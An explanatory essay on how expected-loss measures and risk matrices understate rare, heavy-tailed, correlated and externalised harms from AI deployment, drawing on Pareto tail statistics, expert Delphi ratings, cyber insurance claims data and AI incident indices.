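# How expected-loss estimates undercount rare, correlated and widely spread harms from AI deployment

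## What expected loss measures and how it is used to rank AI risks

Expected loss is the average loss a risk would produce over very many repetitions. An analyst calculates it by listing the possible losses, multiplying each by its probability and adding up the results. Insurers use it as a starting point when they price a policy, and banks do the same when they set money aside for bad loans. Many organisations that use AI systems in their own work or products (deployers) rank risks in a similar way. They list what could go wrong, combine the likelihood and impact of each item, and deal with the largest results first.

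Expected loss works well for risks such as car accidents, which are numerous, fairly small and mostly unconnected. Harm from AI deployment may differ because a few extreme events may cause most of the damage, one faulty model can fail in many companies at once, and some of the harm falls on outsiders or spreads thinly over millions of people. Whether expected loss understates such harm depends a good deal on which of several quantities the term refers to.

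### The sum, and an example

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed in 1981 that a risk is the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what is the outcome if it happens? Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, writes the answers as a list of scenarios, each with a probability *p* and an outcome *y*. If the scenarios cover every possibility and never overlap, then

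expected loss = *p*₁*y*₁ + *p*₂*y*₂ + *p*₃*y*₃ + …

Very different lists of possible losses can produce the same expected loss, so nobody can work out the list from the total.

Suppose 1,000 companies run the same AI model, bought from one model provider (a company that trains a general-purpose model and supplies it to many deployers). In any year, each company has a 1% chance of a failure that costs it $1 million, and it has no other losses. Its expected loss is 0.01 × $1 million, or $10,000 a year, and the total for all 1,000 companies is $10 million a year.

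Each company loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 million in the remaining year, so it never loses the expected $10,000. The standard deviation measures this spread as the typical distance between one year's loss and the mean (strictly, the square root of the average squared distance). For a single company it is about $99,500, ten times the expected loss. For the whole group it is only about $3.1 million if the failures are independent, because good and bad luck largely cancel out across 1,000 companies. Total losses would then fall between $7 million and $13 million in most years.

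Another common measure is the 1-in-200-year loss, the amount that a year's losses have a 0.5% chance of exceeding. That chance is the same every year, so losses can exceed this amount two years in a row. If failures are independent, the 1-in-200-year loss for the group is about $19 million, or 19 failures instead of the usual ten. The $3.1 million and $19 million figures depend heavily on that independence, but the expected loss is $10 million with or without it.

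### Expectation, estimate and score

The $10,000 in the example is a true expectation because the example stipulates the probabilities. Real deployers don't know the probabilities, so they estimate expected loss from past incidents, models and expert judgement, and the estimate can be far off even when the method is sound. A company in the example has a 95% chance of seeing no failure in five years. If it then relied on its records alone, it would estimate its expected loss at zero. Across all 1,000 companies, the average estimate would be about right, but roughly 950 of the estimates would be too low.

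Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of estimating losses in dollars. The matrix is a grid with classes of likelihood along one side and classes of severity along the other. In the procedure Wall describes, experts place each hazard in a numbered row and column, and a formula, usually multiplication, combines the two numbers into a score. But the numbers are only ranks, so a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that multiplying ranks has no defined mathematical meaning.

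A US Army grid that Wall reproduces shows how much a risk score can differ from an expected loss. Its printed scores match a weighted sum, 0.4 times the likelihood rank plus 0.6 times the severity rank. A catastrophic event that almost never happens therefore scores 2.8, the same as a marginal event that is highly likely, while a serious event that is likely scores 3.0. That order might be right or absurd, depending on how many dollars or lives would be lost in a catastrophic event, and the calculation doesn't include that number.

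### Risk in AI law and standards

Legal definitions of risk contain the same two elements. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, defines risk as "the combination of" the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The EU's older regulation on general product safety, from 2023, has a nearly identical definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways gives in its glossary entry *Risk*. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, also treats risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences.

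Defining risk as a "combination" or "composite" of likelihood and severity does not require multiplying the two. That step comes from risk-management practice. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note that the NIST framework calls for organisations to triage, since resources are finite and risks differ in severity. They summarise ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, as advising organisations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and to spend on mitigation in proportion to expected harm. The AI Act's definition does not specify who bears the harm, so a deployer that counts only its own losses measures something narrower than the law describes.

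### How a matrix can reverse a ranking

The risk analyst Tony Cox analyzed these grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different size, which Cox calls range compression, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Where frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe hazards rare, it can do worse than random choice.

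A two-by-two version of Cox's argument, set out by Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, illustrates the last result. In this example, frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 dividing "low" from "high", and the two always add up to 0.75, so more frequent hazards are milder.

- Hazard A has a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10. One rating is high and the other low, so the matrix labels it a medium risk. Its frequency times its severity is 0.065.
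- Hazard B has a frequency of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35. Both ratings are low, so the matrix labels it a low risk. Its product is 0.14, more than twice as large.

Under these assumptions, every hazard labeled medium has a smaller product than every hazard labeled low.

*Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the project-management blog Eight to Late, explains geometrically why choosing the classes more carefully cannot entirely remove the problem. If an analyst halves a hazard's probability and doubles its severity, the expected loss stays the same, so hazards with equal expected loss lie along a downward-sloping curve. The cell borders are vertical and horizontal, so every such curve must cut through cells. Some points in a higher-rated cell will therefore represent smaller expected losses than some points in a lower-rated one.

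Cox proposed minimum conditions for a sensible risk matrix: the top category must always contain larger risks than the bottom one, small changes must not move a hazard straight from bottom to top, and equal risks should share a colour at the extremes. For a three-by-three grid with three colours, the only pattern that satisfies all of them has green in the leftmost column and bottom row, red in the top right cell, and yellow in the rest. This is awkward for rare catastrophes, because a hazard in the least likely row is rated green however severe it is.

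Krisper gives two cases in which risk grids err in opposite directions. In the first, taken from Cox, a US military standard underrates frequent small harm. It rates a one-ounce fuel leak five times an hour as a medium hazard because each spill is negligible, and a ten-pound leak once a week as high, even though the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week. In Krisper's own case, a vehicle grid underrates rare large harm. A car that leaks half a litre of oil a week scores 6, while an aircraft that leaks 100 litres every six months scores 4, even though the aircraft loses 200 litres a year and the car 26. (Krisper puts the car's total at about 100 litres, which understates the gap.)

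It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's worry on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition under which Cox expected problems. Range compression did appear, with hazards in the low category differing in calculated risk by a factor of 1,000. But the real infections produced no reversals between categories. Vatanpour and colleagues found one only after they added artificial data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them. Twelve infections that blood banks had already worked hard to control are a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that Cox's worst case is typical.

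### The MIT Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues ranked AI risks using a Delphi study, a richer method than a matrix. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their ratings after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, from privacy loss to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated severity only in fields they knew, so between 34 and 163 of them judged each risk.

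For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five classes of harm over the next five years. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, defines a negligible financial loss as below $10,000, a minor one as up to $1 million, a substantial one as up to $100 million, a severe one as up to $10 billion and a catastrophic one as $100 billion or more. The classes also covered deaths, environmental damage, privacy, democratic norms and other kinds of harm, and experts had to use the worst level that any of these reached. They gave estimates for two scenarios, one in which organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and one in which they take pragmatic, cost-effective steps.

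Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (such as deception or weapons design) | 3.49 | 21.5% |
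| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competitive dynamics (developers racing one another) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

These very high numbers deserve some caution. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. Some experts nominated themselves, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. The panel also disagreed most about the worst outcomes.

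The ranking has a separate problem that would remain even if every expert were perfectly calibrated. Mean severity averages class numbers, so it treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, even though each class covers dollar amounts at least a hundred times as large as the class below it. A risk that is certain to cause a substantial loss has a mean severity of 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of a negligible or a catastrophic loss. The first has an expected loss of at most $100 million, and the second at least $50 billion. The table contains a milder example, in which three risks share a mean of 3.49 although their probabilities of catastrophe range from 16.6% to 21.5%.

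The catastrophic class also has no upper limit. Its financial range is "$100B-10T+", and its range for deaths starts at one million and includes threats to humanity's existence. A 21.5% chance of a catastrophic loss adds $21.5 billion to the expected loss over five years if the loss is $100 billion and $2.15 trillion if it is $10 trillion, but the survey answer would be the same. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the class minimum, and it would also be rated 5. The percentages therefore measure how likely the panel thought harm was to cross the threshold, but not how far beyond it the harm might go.

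The choice of threshold for catastrophe also matters. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion but raised it after pilot testers objected, partly because some AI-related risks, such as cybercrime, already cause larger losses each year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss falls into no class. They also mention forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold, in one case 800 million deaths, and produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Different people made those forecasts, so the definition may explain only part of the difference.

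MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, on the group's website, plots each risk on two axes, expected severity and likelihood of significant harm. Expected severity already includes likelihood, so a reader who looks for the points furthest up and to the right partly counts likelihood twice.

### Why organisations keep using it

A real expected loss is useful partly because it can be added up. The expected loss of a whole company is the sum of the expected losses of its departments, whether or not their failures have a common cause. Few other measures of risk have this property, and matrix scores don't. The ISO guidance that Vatanpour and colleagues quote warns that no particular number of low risks amounts to a medium one.

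Expected loss also lets a manager compare a data leak with a wrong medical summary or a week without service, if all of them can be expressed in one unit. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly says in its guidance *Safety Risk Matrices* that a single matrix can cover harm to people, environmental damage and lost reputation if an organisation can put them in common terms, such as money. The matrix can then help to decide which issues need treatment first. Pricing a death or a ruined reputation is difficult, but people who rank risks without prices still make such trade-offs, only less openly.

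Expected loss is also useful for setting budgets. If a $2,000 safeguard cuts a company's annual chance of failure from 1% to 0.4%, it saves $6,000 in expected loss and is worth buying; at $9,000 it wouldn't be. An insurer that covered all 1,000 companies could plan on claims of about $10 million a year and, if failures were independent, would seldom face much more. Setting a budget takes more than a ranking, however. The Delphi panel judged the size of each risk but not the cost of reducing it, and money does the most good where it removes the most expected loss per dollar, which may not be where the expected loss is largest.

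Krisper, one of the harsher critics of risk matrices, recommends more quantification. He argues that probability times impact passes the consistency tests that matrices fail, as long as the inputs are real quantities or probability distributions. Cox's results also reveal problems with scores, but not with the true expected loss.

### Three possible faults

The charge that expected loss undercounts harm from AI could mean any of three things, and the remedy differs for each.

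**The estimate of the mean is too low.** If a company in the example also has a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a $500 million failure, its true expected loss rises by $50,000, from $10,000 to $60,000. Ten years of company records would almost certainly not include such a failure, so an estimate based on them would miss the increase. This error is routine with heavy-tailed losses, in which very large events are rare but make up much of the total. The fault here is in the estimate rather than the theory of expected value, since a correct calculation would include the missing $50,000.

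An expected loss can be correct without showing how bad the worst outcome would be. If a single defect made all 1,000 companies fail in the same year, with a 1% chance of that happening, the group's expected loss would still be $10 million, but the only possible bad year would now cost $1 billion. How much this matters also depends on who bears the loss. Wall argues that Kaplan and Garrick's three questions need a fourth, about how the decision-maker feels about the possible outcomes. In an invented earthquake example, he keeps the probability of every cost fixed and varies only the level of cost that the decision-maker regards as a loss. The risk calls for action when that level is 20, but not when it is above roughly 28. Decision-makers need to see the rest of the distribution, because a more accurate mean would help with neither problem.

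**The mean leaves out other people's losses.** In the example, a failure costs the company $1 million. Suppose each failure also costs customers and bystanders $4 million, for which they are never compensated. The full expected loss is then $50,000 per company, but the company counts only $10,000. That figure may be accurate for the company's own losses, but even unlimited data about those losses would leave out the other $40,000.

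## Why past losses understate the average when extreme events dominate

If losses are heavy-tailed, averaging past losses will usually underestimate the expected loss. The size of the underestimate depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger.

### The Pareto distribution

Statisticians often model very large losses with the Pareto distribution, which has a simple formula:

probability that a loss exceeds *x* = (*m* ÷ *x*)^*α*

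Here *m* is the smallest possible loss and *α* is the tail exponent, which sets how fast the probability falls as losses grow. With an exponent of 2, losses above $100 million are 100 times rarer than losses above $10 million. With an exponent of 1 they are ten times rarer, and with an exponent of 0.7, only five times.

The mean is *αm* ÷ (*α* − 1) if the exponent *α* is above 1, and infinite otherwise. Splitting the losses into tenfold bands ($1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and so on) shows why. When the exponent is exactly 1, losses in each band are ten times as large as those in the band below and ten times as rare. Every band therefore adds the same amount to the mean (about $2.3 million if the smallest loss is $1 million), and because the bands never end, the mean is infinite. It is also infinite when the exponent is below 1, since each band then adds more than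 the one before. When the exponent is above 1, each band adds less than the one before, and the total is finite.

Suppose a kind of failure costs at least $1 million and its losses have a tail exponent of 1.1. The median loss is then about $1.9 million, but the mean is $11 million, and only 7% of failures cost more than the mean. The largest 1% of failures, each above $66 million, account for about 66% of the mean. The largest 0.01%, each above $4.3 billion, account for 43%. With an exponent of 3, the mean would be $1.5 million and the largest 1% would account for only 5% of it.

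### What a short record contains

A company that has recorded 100 of these failures has a 37% chance that none cost more than $66 million. In that case, the average recorded loss is about $3.8 million, roughly a third of the true mean. Across all possible records of 100 failures, including those with a loss above $66 million, half have an average below about $5 million.

More data helps surprisingly little. With 10,000 failures the typical average is still only about $7 million, and it would take more than ten billion failures to bring it within 10% of $11 million. (With an exponent of 3, a record of 100 comes that close about nine times in ten.)

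Whatever the length of the records, about nine in ten give an average that is too low. The rest contain a giant loss and give an average that is too high, sometimes by a factor of hundreds. The errors still cancel out across all possible records, as they did for the 1,000 companies in the earlier example, but an organisation has only one record.

An analyst can instead fit a Pareto curve to the losses and calculate the mean from the curve. *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, a review by Chen and Wang (2024), describes a standard tool for this, the Hill estimator, which uses only the largest losses, often the top 1% to 5%. The analyst divides each of these losses by the smallest of them, averages the logarithms of the ratios, and takes the reciprocal of that average to get the curve's exponent.

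This makes better use of the data, but the mean is extremely sensitive to the exponent. If the true exponent is 1.1, an estimate from 100 losses will usually fall between 0.9 and 1.3. The implied mean is infinite at 0.9 and $4.3 million at 1.3. So the analyst may have a good estimate of the curve and still know very little about the expected loss.

### The objection that losses are finite

Chen and Wang argue that infinite-mean models often fit observed losses better than the alternatives, though they accept that no real loss is infinite because there is only so much money in the world. They add that analysts can always cap the losses or use a thinner tail, but that the results then vary with the correction and may mislead.

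A cap on losses makes the mean finite, but the result depends largely on the cap chosen. With a smallest loss of $1 million and an exponent of 0.8, the mean is about $16 million if no loss can exceed $1 billion, and about $75 million if the limit is $1 trillion. The two versions differ only for losses above $1 billion, which are one loss in 250. A record of 100 losses would contain such a loss only a third of the time, and even then it would provide little evidence of where the cap belongs.

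Capping the possible loss matters even when the mean is finite without a cap. In the earlier example, with an exponent of 1.1, a $1 trillion cap lowers the mean from $11 million to $8.5 million, so almost a quarter of the original figure depended on losses above $1 trillion, which may be impossible.

Expected loss is a meaningful number for any real risk, but it is hard to estimate when extreme events dominate. It then depends on the worst loss that could physically or economically happen, and past losses are poor evidence about that. A company can sometimes set a defensible cap on its own losses, because it cannot lose more than it owns, but others bear any damage beyond the cap.

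### When pooling makes the average loss larger

Pooling independent losses normally makes them more predictable, which is why insurance works. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that pooling has the opposite effect for Pareto losses with an infinite mean.

Their theorem compares a company that bears a single loss with one that bears shares of several independent losses with the same distribution, where the shares add up to one. If the tail exponent is 1 or below, the pooled loss is more likely than the single loss to exceed any given amount above the smallest possible loss. Every percentile of the pooled loss is therefore higher, including the median and the 1-in-200 loss.

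For example, suppose two companies each face a loss with an exponent of exactly 1 and a minimum of $1 million. Alone, each has a 10% chance of losing more than $10 million. If they split both losses equally, each pays more than $10 million when the total exceeds $20 million. One loss of more than $19 million is enough, because the other is at least $1 million. The chance of at least one loss that large is 10.2%, and combinations of two medium-sized losses raise each company's chance of paying more than $10 million to about 11.5%.

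When two companies pool their losses, each pays only half of its own loss but also pays half of the other's. When the exponent is 1, a loss twice as large is half as likely, so these two effects nearly cancel, but pooling is still worse because two smaller losses can add up to a large one. With a smaller exponent, doubling the size of a loss cuts its probability by less than half, so pooling clearly makes large losses more likely for each company. With an exponent of 2, doubling the size cuts the probability to a quarter, so pooling protects against large losses, as it usually does.

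Each member's risk of a large loss grows with the size of the pool. With an exponent of 0.8, a company on its own has a 0.5% chance of losing more than about $750 million. If 100 companies share losses equally, each has a 0.5% chance of losing more than about $2.4 billion.

The theorem also applies to estimates from past losses, because averaging 100 past losses is the same calculation as averaging the losses in a pool of 100 companies. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2026), which reviews the later results, reports a proof that the pooled loss keeps getting larger in this sense as the shares become more even, when the losses are Pareto with an infinite mean. So the average of past losses tends to rise as the record gets longer, and never settles.

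The conditions are strict:

- **The mean must be infinite.** For identically distributed losses with a finite mean, the result fails unless all the losses are always equal. Vincent shows that pooling independent losses then leaves the mean unchanged and reduces variability, which is the ordinary case for insurance.
- **The losses must follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of at most 1, or a related distribution with a tail at least as heavy.** They must also share the same distribution, although Vincent extends the result to some losses that differ by comparing the pool with bearing one loss picked at random.
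- **The losses must be independent or have a weak form of negative dependence,** in which a small loss for one company makes small losses for the others less likely.

Chen and colleagues also prove a version of their result for losses that don't happen every year. In this version, each loss occurs only if some rare event triggers it, and the companies may have the same trigger or different ones.

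A risk-averse person who maximises expected utility would typically assign both positions an expected utility of minus infinity, so the theorem gives that person no reason to prefer either. The theorem does matter to a bank or insurer that sets its capital by a percentile, such as the 1-in-200-year loss.

Real losses are capped, so their mean is finite and the full theorem no longer applies. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) shows that in an equal pool, the penalty still holds for amounts up to the cap divided by the number of members. For 100 companies and a $1 trillion cap, that limit is $10 billion, which includes almost anything a company would plan for. With a $1 billion cap, the limit is only $10 million, and pooling may well reduce the losses that threaten a company's survival. Whether pooling works can therefore depend on the unknown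 cap, as the mean does.

### Exponents in other fields

These results would be a curiosity if real losses had exponents of 2 or 3. Chen and Wang collect published estimates, many of which are much lower:

| Kind of loss | Tail exponent | Fall in probability when size rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | 4- to 5-fold |
| Cyber incidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | 4- to 5-fold |
| Banks' operational losses | 0.7 to 1.2 | 5- to 16-fold |
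| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 | 4- to 32-fold |
| Fighting wildfires in Alberta | about 0.85 | 7-fold |

Operational losses, such as those from fraud and failed systems, are perhaps the closest of these to the everyday failures of a deployed AI system. The estimates come from Marco Moscadelli's 2004 analysis of more than 40,000 losses in eight lines of banking business. Six of the eight exponents were below 1, but only two were significantly below 1 at the 95% level.

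Infinite means may not be typical. Chen and Wang chose their examples to illustrate infinite-mean models and call the selection subjective. They also note that a standard Swiss document for testing insurers' solvency uses default exponents between 1 and 2, which give finite means, for most major damage losses. No dataset can prove that a mean is infinite, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper, because every finite set of losses has a finite average. Still, in several fields the data cannot rule out an exponent near or below 1, and there a simple average of past losses is unreliable.

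### A study of cyber insurance claims

The most relevant recent evidence is *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, a study of cyber insurance by Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (September 2026). Catastrophic cyber events are too rare to fit a curve to. An earlier dataset contains only 24 in 30 years, and only six in the last ten. Henderson and colleagues therefore studied smaller events of the same kind, which they call kittens. These hit at least two organisations but cost less than $1 billion in total.

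The analysis began with insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Google's Gemini, a language model, labeled each claim as an isolated loss or as part of a wider event, which grouped over 5,000 claims into more than 150 events. A manual check of 600 claims found four errors.

The claims don't show how much each event cost, because insurers pay nothing below a policy's deductible or above its limit, and open claims contain only estimates. Henderson and colleagues used the number of victims as a proxy, giving more weight to claims from years with fewer claims in the dataset. The proxy passed a rough test, as all four events in the period known to have cost about $1 billion or more ranked in the top ten by weighted victims, and three of them took the top three places.

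To test whether a Pareto-type curve was plausible, they next fitted one to the victim counts and measured the largest gap between the curve and the data. They then generated many artificial datasets from the fitted curve and measured the same gap in each. The gap was larger than the real one in 52% of the artificial datasets, far above the 10% they required. The fitted tail exponent was 0.74. (Their paper gives 1.74, the exponent of the probability density, which is always one higher.) By their estimate, a tenfold rise in size makes an event five to seven times rarer.

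Finally, they extrapolated by refitting the curve to 10,000 random resamples of the data and calculating from each fit how often events larger than MOVEit would occur. MOVEit, a 2023 attack through file-transfer software, had the most victims of any event in the dataset. The table uses their assumption that an event of its size costs $2 billion. The last column divides each loss by its return period, which gives the minimum that events of at least that size add to the expected annual loss.

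| Size compared with MOVEit | Loss | Average return period | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $2 billion | 4.2 years | $0.5 billion |
| 10 times | $20 billion | 28 years | $0.7 billion |
| 100 times | $200 billion | 206 years | $1.0 billion |
| 1,000 times | $2 trillion | 906 years | $2.2 billion |

The larger events contribute more to the expected loss per year even though they are rarer, which is always true when the exponent is below 1. Five years of claims are unlikely to include any event from the lower rows, so averaging those claims would leave out most of the expected loss.

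Henderson and colleagues estimate that the 100-fold event would cost $100 billion to $250 billion, which they regard as catastrophic but not extraordinary for insurance. Five natural disasters in the last 20 years cost more than $100 billion, and two of those cost more than $200 billion. They also suspect that their estimate is too pessimistic, because people react to a spreading attack. During the destructive NotPetya attack of 2017, companies not yet infected switched off their computers.

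That conclusion is reasonable for a single $200 billion event, but the figure of 206 years is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years across the resamples. It is also an average of return periods, which makes large events seem rarer than an average of annual probabilities would. Suppose one fit gives a return period of 20 years and another gives 392. Their average is 206 years, but the average annual probability is 2.6%, or about once in 38 years.

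The historical record also gives some reason for concern. The model predicts one event ten times MOVEit's size every 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, there were nine such events between 1998 and 2026. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the damage occurred before 2005, and that a slightly higher cost for MOVEit leaves only one such event since then. This is a fair answer, but it means the comparison depends heavily on the years and dollar figure chosen.

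The tail could be thinner than the pure Pareto curve implies, because a lognormal curve, which has a finite mean, and a Pareto curve with a gradual cut-off both fitted the data about as well. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure Pareto curve because they wanted a worst case.

The study also uses the number of victims as a proxy for cost, so its exponent of 0.74 applies to dollars only if costs rise in proportion to the number of victims. If ten times as many victims meant only five times the cost, the exponent for dollars would be about 1.06 and the mean would be finite. The study is therefore good evidence that cyber events have a heavy tail, but weak evidence that their mean cost would be infinite without a cap.

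### What is known about losses from AI

The best attempt to track AI failures against use is an index in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents by a group that includes insurers, academics and staff of AI companies. The index was meant to be similar to road deaths per mile driven.

The incident index averages four series: publicly reported incidents, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's disclosures. The usage index combines user numbers, messages, tokens processed (the units of text that models read and write) and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index rose to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

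The direction of this result stayed the same in 44 of the 45 variations in which Trout and colleagues left out one or two data series. The data are weak, as they acknowledge at length. There are only three yearly points, and several series have no figures for 2023. The incident index combines actual harm, harm that companies prevented (by banning accounts, for example), and allegations in court. Companies also have good reasons not to disclose internal failures. The usage figures mostly reflect consumers, although the report is mainly about businesses.

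Even a perfect version of the index would measure only frequency. Expected loss per unit of use is the number of incidents per unit multiplied by the average loss per incident. An 80% fall in incidents per unit therefore lowers the expected loss only if the average loss per incident has risen less than fivefold, and a rise of that size could go unnoticed when losses are heavy-tailed. If the smallest loss were $1 million and the tail exponent fell from 1.5 to 1.07, the mean loss would rise from $3 million to about $15 million, enough to cancel the fall in frequency. The median would rise only from $1.6 million to $1.9 million, so most companies would notice little change.

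Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are growing. Their example from 2022 is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company in Minnesota was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search results, which allegedly lost the solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since brought wrongful-death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues suggest each could settle for millions or tens of millions.

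These cases are consistent with a heavy tail but don't establish one. Trout and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and the largest loss in a growing set of incidents tends to rise even if the underlying distribution stays the same. They write only that the distribution "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody controls the extreme risks.

Estimating a tail exponent for AI losses would require the dollar cost of many incidents, which public databases rarely record. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which held 1,498 incidents in June 2026, rates each incident for ten kinds of harm using ranked classes of severity. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), who analyse the tracker in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, explain that severity information in such databases is often noisy or missing. Ranks also don't measure how much worse one harm is than another, so they can't be used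 to calculate a tail exponent, just as the scores in a risk matrix can't be meaningfully added.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built another dataset, *RiskNet*, by filtering hundreds of millions of records, mostly news articles, for AI incidents and grouping reports of the same event. But they too record severity as a category. The number of reports on an incident would be a poor substitute for its cost, because a chatbot's embarrassing remark can attract more reports than an expensive failure that a company settles privately.

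Without data on extreme AI losses, researchers borrow the tail of the loss distribution from other fields or assume one. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on underwriting AI agents, checks its severity scale against documented losses from cyberattacks and software failures, but does not estimate how often real AI agents would cause claims. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, derives a Pareto-like tail from a mathematical model in which damage jumps once some property of an AI system, such as its computing resources, crosses a threshold. The result holds only if that property itself has a suitable tail, so the model describes one way extreme losses could arise but does not establish that they do.

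The claim that AI losses have a heavy tail is therefore an inference. It is plausible because many AI failures would resemble the cyber and operational losses for which researchers have found low exponents, and some would appear in the same insurance claims. It would still be wrong to present the 0.7 exponent from cyber insurance as a measurement of AI risk.

Better records would help only slowly. Insurers would need roughly 400 tail losses of known cost to tell an exponent of 0.9 from one of 1.1 with reasonable confidence. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles about every four months, so by the time insurers had collected that many losses, the earliest would come from systems that few companies still used.

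## What changes when many companies depend on the same model

A year's losses can be catastrophic even if no single loss is large, provided enough failures happen at once. This can happen when many companies run the same AI model, because a flaw in the model can affect them all. Their combined expected loss doesn't reflect this risk, because it is the sum of their individual expected losses whether they fail together or separately.

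### Two versions of the same example

In the earlier example, 1,000 companies each have a 1% annual chance of losing $1 million. If their failures are independent, one company's chatbot might misquote a price in March and another's agent might delete some files in August. If the failures share a cause, a single fault in the model makes all 1,000 companies lose $1 million in the same year.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
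|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a year without losses | 0.004% | 99% |
| Standard deviation | $3.1 million | $99.5 million |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $19 million | $1 billion |

A company that looks only at its own losses has no reason to care whether failures are independent or share a cause, because its own risk is the same either way. The difference matters to anyone who bears many of the losses, such as an insurer or a model provider that has to compensate its customers. A reserve of $20 million covers the losses in almost every year if failures are independent, but if they share a cause, it goes unused in 99 years out of 100 and is far too small in the other.

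The table also uses a fixed cost of $1 million per failure, no matter how many companies fail at once. Each failure can cost more when many happen together, and then even the expected loss would differ.

### How correlation enters the total

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, shows where the gap comes from. For *n* companies with equally variable losses,

variance of the total = *nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρσ*²

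Here *σ* is the standard deviation of one company's losses ($99,500), and *ρ* is the average correlation between the losses of two companies. Correlation is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide.

The first term adds up the companies' own variances. The second adds the variance created when pairs of companies tend to lose money in the same year. Each of the 1,000 companies pairs with 999 others, so the second term covers 999,000 pairings, while the first covers 1,000 companies. If the correlation is 0, the second term is zero and the standard deviation is √1,000 × $99,500, or $3.1 million. If the correlation is 1, the standard deviation is 1,000 × $99,500, or $99.5 million.

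Because pairs outnumber companies so heavily, a correlation too small to notice between any two companies can account for most of the variance in the group's total loss. A correlation of 0.001 doubles the variance. At 0.01 the standard deviation is $10.4 million, and at 0.1 it is $31.6 million. However many companies are added, the standard deviation per company never falls below *σ*√*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.1, that minimum is about $31,500, three times each company's expected loss.

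Average correlation still leaves out a good deal. Consider two groups of 1,000 companies, in which every company again has a 1% chance of losing $1 million:

- **Ten models.** Each model serves 100 companies and has its own 1% annual chance of a fault that makes all 100 fail.
- **One model with a rare fault.** Most failures are independent, but there is a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a fault that makes every company fail.

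Both groups have an expected loss of $10 million, an average correlation of 0.099 and a standard deviation of about $31.5 million. With ten models, the 1-in-200-year loss is $100 million, and a $1 billion loss in a single year will practically never happen. With one model, the 1-in-200-year loss is $18 million, slightly less than if all failures were independent. But about once in a thousand years, that group loses $1 billion. An organisation that looked at these four measures would probably conclude that the group with one model was safer.

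### Ten years of records contain ten draws

Shared faults also make the usual way of estimating expected loss unreliable. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a failure each year, and the failures are independent, ten years of records provide 10,000 observations with about 100 failures. The estimated probability will usually be within about 10% of the true value.

If all failures come from a shared fault, the spreadsheet still has 10,000 rows, but the fault has had only ten chances to appear, one each year. There is a 90% chance that it never appeared. The records then contain no losses, and the estimated expected loss is zero. There is a 9% chance that it appeared exactly once, which would put 1,000 failures in the records and make the estimate ten times too high.

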